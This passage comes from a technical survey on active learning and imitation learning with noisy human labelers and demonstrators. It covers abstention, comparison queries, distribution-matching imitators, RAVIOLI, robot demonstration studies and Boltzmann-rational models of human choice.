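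The assumption is stronger than the claim that hard inputs get noisier labels, because OLAS recomputes the entropy after every round of training. Suppose the classifier first gives an input a 50% chance of being positive and later gives it 95%. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.20, so the model of the labeler predicts fewer errors on that input, although the person hasn't changed and hasn't seen the classifier's prediction. There is no obvious mechanism by which training the classifier would change the person's errors. The assumption is also doubtful because, as discussed for CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, the inputs that are hard for a model only partly overlap with those that are hard for people.

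Ahadi and colleagues report that OLAS reaches the highest or nearly the highest accuracy in most of their tests, including tests on real warranty claims. When simulated labelers err according to the same kind of formula that the method optimizes, good results mainly confirm that the optimization works. A test with crowd labels of music genres includes some human error, but it is partly synthetic, and the workers didn't answer OLAS's queries. These results are recent evidence that matching people to inputs could help in practice, but they don't show that people's errors follow the classifier's entropy.

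### When a run of similar queries helps

Reaction isn't always harmful. Huang and colleagues, who described the person puzzled by a page selling basketball jerseys, cite experiments in which people first declined to label such pages, then suddenly settled on a rule after seeing several of them. They call this an epiphany. People sorting texts about cooking, for example, reached separate decisions about cooking supplies and culinary services.

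In their model, the labeler declines every query from an unfamiliar region until an epiphany occurs. Each new input from that region has a fixed probability of triggering the epiphany, after which the labeler always answers correctly there. If that probability is 5%, the epiphany takes 20 queries on average. For noiseless labels, their bound adds about 260 queries to those needed to learn the familiar region, which guarantees success with 95% probability. The learner needs the full number of queries only if a good rule depends on the unfamiliar region, and it may not.

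A selective sampler that concentrates on jersey pages could trigger the epiphany sooner than random labeling would. But in the model, people always settle on the correct label. A real person might count jerseys as basketball after seeing team shirts but exclude them after seeing fashion. The order of the learner's questions would then affect the labels of the whole region. Huang and colleagues tested their algorithms in simulations, which can't show how often this happens.

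### Letting people decline

A person who may answer "I don't know" doesn't have to guess the label of a blurry image. Angluin and colleagues proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class from a labeler who sometimes lies, an efficient algorithm can also learn it from one who instead sometimes declines to answer. In both cases the learner can also ask whether its current rule is correct, and it receives a true counterexample if it isn't. They also consider a version of the task in which the final rule may classify declined inputs either way, so its answer doesn't count on an image that a person can't identify as a 5 or a 7.

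Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, use a labeler's refusals to answer to help locate the boundary. To find a threshold, their algorithm repeatedly queries the three points that divide the current interval into quarters. If the labeler answers significantly more often at an outer point than at the middle one, the threshold must be closer to the middle one, so the algorithm discards the quarter beyond the outer point. It also compares the labels themselves and acts on whichever evidence becomes significant first.

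The refusals help only if they keep getting more frequent as queries approach the threshold. If the labeler declines 68% of queries everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, the refusals contain no information about a threshold at 0.3. Yan and colleagues therefore require the chance of an answer to fall by at least a fixed proportion whenever the distance to the threshold shrinks by a third.

*Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* compares two labelers to show how many queries abstention can save. The first always answers, with a label margin equal to the distance from the threshold. The second declines with probability one minus the distance and is always right when it answers. Locating the threshold to within 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 queries with the first labeler and 100 with the second, ignoring constants and logarithms. Near the threshold, the first labeler is almost guessing. The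 second answers 1% of queries at a distance of 0.01 and 2% at 0.02, and telling those rates apart takes far fewer queries than working out the correct label from the first labeler's answers.

With informative refusals, the guarantee doesn't depend on the accuracy of the labels. Yan and colleagues say this is because a noisy label may mislead the learner but an abstention never does. That is true under their conditions, which require people to decline equally often at equal distances on both sides of the boundary. A teacher with a pass mark of 0.50 might hesitate most over essays at 0.55, because they look weak but deserve to pass. The refusals would then point to 0.55, and the algorithm could discard the correct threshold before the labels could correct the error.

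The method also assumes that people can tell when they don't know the answer and are willing to admit it. A crowd worker who is paid only for labels has a reason to guess. The algorithm queries the same three points many times and relies on each answer being independent of the earlier ones, but a person who has declined once may decline again to be consistent.

### Asking for comparisons

A learner can also ask the labeler which of two inputs is more positive, for example which of two patients looks healthier. In *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020), Hopkins, Kane and colleagues combine these comparisons with ordinary labels to learn general halfspaces.

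With noiseless answers, comparisons help because the learner can infer labels it never requested. If patient A is healthy and patient B looks healthier than A, then B is healthy too. For a halfspace, each answer restricts the weights of the underlying linear function, and the learner infers a point's label when every function consistent with the answers gives that point the same label.

A single wrong comparison can invalidate these inferences, so Hopkins and colleagues first sort a sample using many noisy comparisons. With high probability, no input ends up far from its true position in the order, and the learner relies only on well-separated pairs. Under Massart noise, the number of queries then grows only as a power of log(1/ε) for a broad family of input distributions, including Gaussian ones. With high probability, the resulting rule agrees with the Bayes classifier on every input it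 classifies, though it may leave a small share unclassified.

The noise condition now applies to pairs as well as single inputs. Every comparison must be right with probability at least 1/2 + λ, however similar the two inputs are. People can't meet this condition when comparing two nearly identical scans. The bound on the number of queries also contains a factor of 1/λ¹⁰, which is about 10,000 for a labeler who is right 90% of the time and about 10 million for one who is right 70% of the time. This is an upper bound, so a practical method might need far fewer queries, but the bound doesn't guarantee a saving at any realistic scale.

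Hopkins and colleagues also analyze Tsybakov noise, where comparisons become unreliable as the two inputs become more alike. The exponential saving in queries then disappears. For κ = 2, their lower bound on the number of queries grows as 1/ε, and their upper bound grows as the 14th power of 1/ε. They conclude that the main advantage of comparisons under this noise is the reliability of the final rule rather than fewer queries.

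The model also assumes that people give the same answer whenever they see the same pair. Crowd workers often change their labels, but a learner can make any labeler consistent by recording the first answer and never asking again, as Angluin and colleagues point out for label queries. The model's assumption that errors on different pairs don't share a cause is more demanding. If people prefer longer responses regardless of quality, sorting many pairs reliably ranks the responses by length instead of quality.

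Comparisons remove one way that the choice of queries can affect a labeler's answers. If a run of borderline patients makes a doctor stricter about whom to call healthy, the doctor may still rank any two patients in the same order. The learner can then recover the order from comparisons even while the doctor's threshold moves. It still needs ordinary labels to locate the boundary in that order, and those labels come from patients near the boundary, where a change in strictness affects the labels most.

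## Human demonstrators: noisy actions instead of noisy labels

In imitation learning, a learner acquires a skill from a person who demonstrates it, called the demonstrator. The input is a state, such as a camera image of a road, and the label is an action, such as a turn of the wheel. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. In the interactive version, the learner acts on its own and may ask the demonstrator what to do in the current state.

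The five premises apply here too, but a wrong action, unlike a wrong label, affects later inputs. For example, a wrong turn can put a car somewhere the demonstrator would never have driven. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) cites Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell's result that if a learner trained only on recorded demonstrations has an error rate of ε on the demonstrator's states, its errors on its own path can grow as T²ε over T steps. DAgger, which Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, reduces this growth by having the demonstrator give the right action in every state the learner reaches.

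When the demonstrator is almost deterministic and the learner's class contains the right policy, choosing the queries can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Cohen and colleagues credit a 2014 result by Judah and others with reducing that number from about T³/ε to about T·log(T³/ε). For T = 100 steps and ε = 0.01, that is about 1,800 labels instead of 100 million, ignoring constants. But human demonstrators are rarely deterministic, and their variation is not always error.

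### Two ways round an obstacle

Suppose a robot is heading for a box, and the person demonstrating steers it left around the box half the time and right the other half. Both routes are equally good, so the person never makes a mistake, but the label margin (with more than two actions, the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable ones) is zero. Massart's condition therefore fails, and Tsybakov's also fails if the robot reaches this state with positive probability.

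Now let the person also slip occasionally and drive into the box. The outcome depends on what the learner copies.

| | Left | Right | Into the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| Learner that copies the most probable action | 100% or 0% | 0% or 100% | 0% |
| Learner that copies the whole distribution | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| Learner that averages the steering angles | 0% | 0% | 100% |

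Copying the most probable action removes the slips. A learner that matches the demonstrator's action distribution reproduces them, and over 100 such boxes it has a 98% chance of hitting at least one. But matching the distribution requires no margin condition, because the learner only has to estimate the probabilities, not decide which is larger.

In this state, "left" and "right" are tied as the most probable action. No number of queries can break the tie, and breaking it would be pointless. If the learner treated both as a single action, "go round", the label margin would be 0.92 and a few answers would be enough. But the demonstrator's choices alone don't show that the two routes are equivalent, so someone has to specify this.

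### Copying the whole distribution

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. Start with a list of candidate policies for the demonstrator, each with a prior weight.
2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, update the weights by Bayes' rule.
3. Keep each candidate whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the candidates ranked above it.
4. Give each action the lowest probability that any of these candidates assigns to it.
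5. Choose an action with those probabilities. If they add up to less than 1, use the remaining probability to hand the decision to the demonstrator.

At the box, one candidate might predict left and right equally often, and another might predict 70% left and 30% right. The lowest probability is 50% for left and 30% for right, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. Once only the 50–50 candidate remains, the imitator stops asking, even though the label margin is still zero. How often it asks depends on how much the candidate models of the person disagree, not on how predictable the person is.

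Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. Some clients want variety, such as vegetarian options two-thirds of the time, and a client quits once the evidence reaches 100 to 1 that the recommendations come from the wrong distribution. If a learner always chose the most probable option, a client who wanted that mix would leave after at most 12 recommendations. The imitator considered about half a million candidate policies and made an average of 487 queries in 32,768 time steps, and no client quit in 20 runs. Only about three-eighths of the steps involved a request, so the imitator needed help with about 4% of requests.

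The proven guarantee is much weaker. It bounds the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities, which allows the number of queries to grow as T^(2/3). With two actions, a prior weight of 0.01 on the true policy and α = 0.001, the bound allows a query at every step for about the first five trillion steps. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether they can improve the bound.

The guarantee also assumes that the demonstrator's true policy is among the candidates. This is a demanding form of the second premise, because a candidate must get every probability right. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computational model will always differ somewhat from a real demonstrator, and they leave approximate matches to later work. But their candidates may depend on the entire history, so the list could in principle include people who tire or change their minds. The fourth premise then depends on which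 candidates the designer includes.

Their strongest result is that a dangerous event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control stays unlikely with the imitator in control. This requires that neither the demonstrator nor the environment react to who chose the earlier actions, which is a version of the fifth premise. A demonstrator who becomes careless because the machine usually performs well would violate this condition.

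### Copying the most probable action

RAVIOLI, the imitation learning algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, is designed to perform as well as a noiseless expert, a policy that always takes the demonstrator's most probable action. It runs for T episodes of H steps each, with a separate copy of SAGE for each of the H steps. Each copy queries the demonstrator for an action only when the estimated margin is small relative to its uncertainty.

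Sekhari and colleagues prove that only small margins on the noiseless expert's path count. Applying earlier theory directly would require a large margin in every state the learner might reach, which is unrealistic for a human driver, who is confident in ordinary traffic but may not be in an emergency that the learner has caused. The learner stays on the expert's path as long as it takes the expert's actions, so it must first depart from a state on that path. Either the margin there is small, or the learner's estimate is badly wrong, which becomes rare as answers accumulate. The learner can lose at most about H over the rest of the episode, however unsure the person would be in the states that follow.

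Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of queries is at most

H·(small-margin steps on the expert's path) + H²·Reg·E/ε²,

if Reg, the regression regret, and E, the eluder dimension, are the same at every step. Take H = 20, ε = 0.2, Reg = 10 and E = 4, and let 1% of the steps on the path have small margins. The bound is then 4T + 400,000 queries, compared with 20T if the learner asks at every step, so it guarantees a saving only after 25,000 episodes.

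The box shows how the condition can fail even when the human makes no errors. If the path passes one such box in every episode, the first term alone is H·T, the total number of steps, so the bound guarantees no saving. The regret bound is equally uninformative. In ordinary selective sampling, a wrong prediction adds almost nothing to the regret when the two labels are almost equally likely. RAVIOLI's bound has to allow for the loss of a whole episode, because two actions can be almost equally likely without being equally good.

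Sekhari and colleagues also prove that querying an expert can be exponentially better than learning from recordings. They construct a task in which the label margin never falls below about 1/4 on the noiseless expert's path, but any learner limited to recordings of a noisy expert needs on the order of 2^H of them.

Such a gap can arise in a simple corridor of 20 steps. At each step the demonstrator takes the right action 75% of the time, and any wrong action leads out of the corridor for good. Only one recording in 237 reaches the last step, so collecting 31 actions there takes about 7,300 recordings. An interactive learner asks the demonstrator 31 times at the first step, takes the majority action, and repeats this at each later step. With 620 independent answers in total, it gets the whole corridor right 97% of the time. In a corridor twice as long, the interactive learner would need 1,240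 answers, while collecting 31 actions at the last step would take about 2.3 million recordings. Real demonstrators usually recover from a slip, so recordings of people should be more useful than in this example.

Sekhari and colleagues used Cartpole, a simulation in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The only expert was simulated. It followed a trained optimal policy in states that policy normally reaches and chose actions at random in all others, so the noise was confined to states where, according to the theory, it is harmless. RAVIOLI improved more slowly per round than DAgger, which queried the expert at every step, but it made far fewer queries. The result supports the theory under its own assumptions but does not show whether human errors follow the same pattern.

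### Correcting a robot after the fact

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested interactive labeling with ten students, who taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster of four. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more to train one policy and corrected 40 of the robot's own attempts to train another. The order of these two tasks was balanced across participants. To correct an attempt, students watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to show what the robot should have done.

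| | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations and corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | about 60% | about 40% |
| Average error in arm extension on held-out data | 2.1 mm | 3.4 mm |
| Average error in rotation on held-out data | 0.009 radians | 0.014 radians |

Selection explains part of the gap. The robot's mistakes led it into states that required backing up or turning sharply, which the participants' own demonstrations rarely included. To test whether the answers themselves also changed, Laskey and colleagues had five participants give new demonstrations and then try to reproduce their own controls through the correction interface. The correlation between the original and reproduced controls was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for arm extension. The states were the same both times, so harder states can't explain the mismatch. The change in how participants gave their answers probably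 changed the answers, although the study didn't measure how closely people would match themselves if they used the controller twice.

Random errors had a much milder effect. When the team replaced a simulated supervisor's labels with random actions 30% of the time, learning took more data, but both approaches still reached the supervisor's performance. Independent errors alone therefore don't seem to explain the difficulty of learning from people.

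The proof that interactive learning has an exponential advantage assumes that a person is equally reliable when demonstrating and when answering a query. Laskey and colleagues' participants were not, at least with this interface, so their results don't contradict the proof. With DAgger, participants also had to answer a query for every state, so the study doesn't show how people respond to a few selected queries.

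A learner could avoid relying on corrections after the fact by handing the controls to the demonstrator, as Cohen and colleagues' imitator does. But taking over for a single step is awkward for a person. Cohen and colleagues describe a method by Hoque and others (2021) that leaves the demonstrator in charge until the learner's estimated error falls well below the level that triggered the request. This takes more queries but interrupts the person less often.

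### Demonstrators of different skill

Mistakes also depend on who demonstrates. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, recorded six people remotely operating a simulated robot arm. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each gave 50 demonstrations per task. The table shows how often policies trained on the 100 demonstrations from each pair succeeded at putting a can in a bin and a square nut on a rod. The policies with memory used earlier observations as well as the current one.

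| Demonstrators | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Nut, no memory | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |
| Adequate | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
| Experienced | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |

On the harder task, skill mattered more than quantity. A policy with memory succeeded 55% of the time when trained on 200 demonstrations from the inexperienced and adequate pairs, and 66% when trained on 100 from the experienced pair. But each group had only two people, and the figures are for the best version of each policy during training, which inflates all the success rates.

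The effect of poor demonstrations depended on whether the policy had memory. Adding the inexperienced pair's 100 demonstrations to the experienced pair's raised success on the nut task from 66% to 73% for the policy with memory, but lowered it from 59% to 47% for the one without. Memory may help because people's actions depend on more than what is currently in view, such as which way they have already started round an obstacle. A single label probability for each current observation can't capture this dependence.

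Mandlekar and colleagues' policies normally predicted a mixture of possible actions. On a two-armed task with data from all six demonstrators, predicting a single action instead reduced the success rate from about 65% to 27%, a relative drop of 58%. This fits the box example, where averaging two good actions produces a bad one, but it doesn't separate the effects of differences in strategy from those of differences in skill. The mixed-skill recordings are still used as a benchmark. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) uses 900 of them to train a normalizing flow, a model that can represent a whole distribution of actions.

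### The Boltzmann model

Another approach is to infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and then pursue that goal directly. This could correct a consistent mistake, which copying either the distribution or the most probable action would reproduce. It requires a model of how people's goals produce their actions. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

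P(a | s) ∝ exp(β·Q(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s, and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best action.

With two actions whose values differ by Δ, the label margin is tanh(βΔ/2). At β = 2, the margin is 0.1 for a difference of 0.1, 0.76 for a difference of 1 and over 0.99 for a difference of 3. The person is therefore unsure only when the two actions are almost equally good, and their random choices lose at most about 0.28/β in value per decision on average. The model also handles the box correctly, because it gives two equally good routes equal probabilities.

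If people behaved this way, the third premise would always hold, because the best action would always be the most probable. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary with the state, which can represent people who are less reliable in some situations. The best action is still the most probable as long as β is positive.

The main argument for the Boltzmann-rational model is convenience. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it by assuming only that a person's expected reward falls short of the maximum by some amount, and choosing the distribution with the most entropy. This justifies the model as a default when nothing else is known, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

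The model can also go wrong when options resemble each other. If one route passes to the left of the box and three nearly identical routes pass to the right, and all four are equally good, the model gives the left route a probability of 25%. *LESS is More* (2020) proposes an alternative that gives similar routes less weight, which raises the left route's probability to 50%.

Systematic mistakes are a more serious problem. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, list several from psychology, including a preference for immediate rewards, an exaggerated sense of control and a tendency to underestimate inertia. They also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumed the Boltzmann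 model would tend to infer that they wanted to land short of the pad. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) reports that, in a different setting, a model that allows for consistent mistakes predicted human behavior better than the Boltzmann model did.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Some errors in the model are easy to reduce. In a study of seven people, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) estimated β from their behavior instead of setting it to 1. Participants steered through a grid with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from the steering but mattered less for the comparisons, which people made almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner chose which kind of feedback to request. People's reliability thus depends on the kind of feedback, and a learner that ignores this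 may request the wrong kind. Fitting β required data from tasks whose goals were already known, and a new project would have to collect that data.

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that a learner that treats systematic mistakes as random noise may infer a goal so badly that it would do better to keep its initial guess. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues instead tried to learn the mistakes from data. Averaged over a range of simulated demonstrators, this worked better than assuming either perfect or Boltzmann behavior. But according to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that learning the mistakes is difficult without prior knowledge about the person.

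Hong and colleagues ask how accurate a model of the person needs to be. They show that for any task with continuous actions, any recorded data, and any discrepancy between the model and the person, however small, there is a possible demonstrator within that discrepancy for whom the squared error in the inferred goal is more than half its largest possible value. The recorded actions are also the ones this demonstrator is most likely to take. The construction is artificial because it changes the demonstrator's behavior only at exactly the recorded actions, not at almost identical ones.

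Their positive result rules out such demonstrators by requiring the log-probabilities of actions to be strongly concave in the parameters that describe the goal. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't reverse the effect. Then

expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c)·D,

where c measures the strength of the concavity and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the person's behavior. The bound is linear in the squared error, so the error itself shrinks more slowly. With c = 2, a divergence of 0.01 allows a typical error of 0.1, and reducing that to 0.01 requires a model with a hundredth of the divergence. The condition can also fail in simple navigation tasks.

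For people who misjudge how the world responds to their actions, Hong and colleagues bound D by a multiple of the size of the misjudgment. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 80,000. Even a misjudgment of one part in a thousand gives a bound of 80, which is too large to be a practical guarantee.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In Lunar Lander, they trained a policy to imitate the ten players' pooled behavior and treated it as the true human. They then moved the learner's model step by step from near-optimal play toward this policy, and the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. This is good evidence that a partial correction helps when it points in the right direction, but weaker evidence about the models a project would really use, because the researchers built each improved model from the policy it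 had to match.
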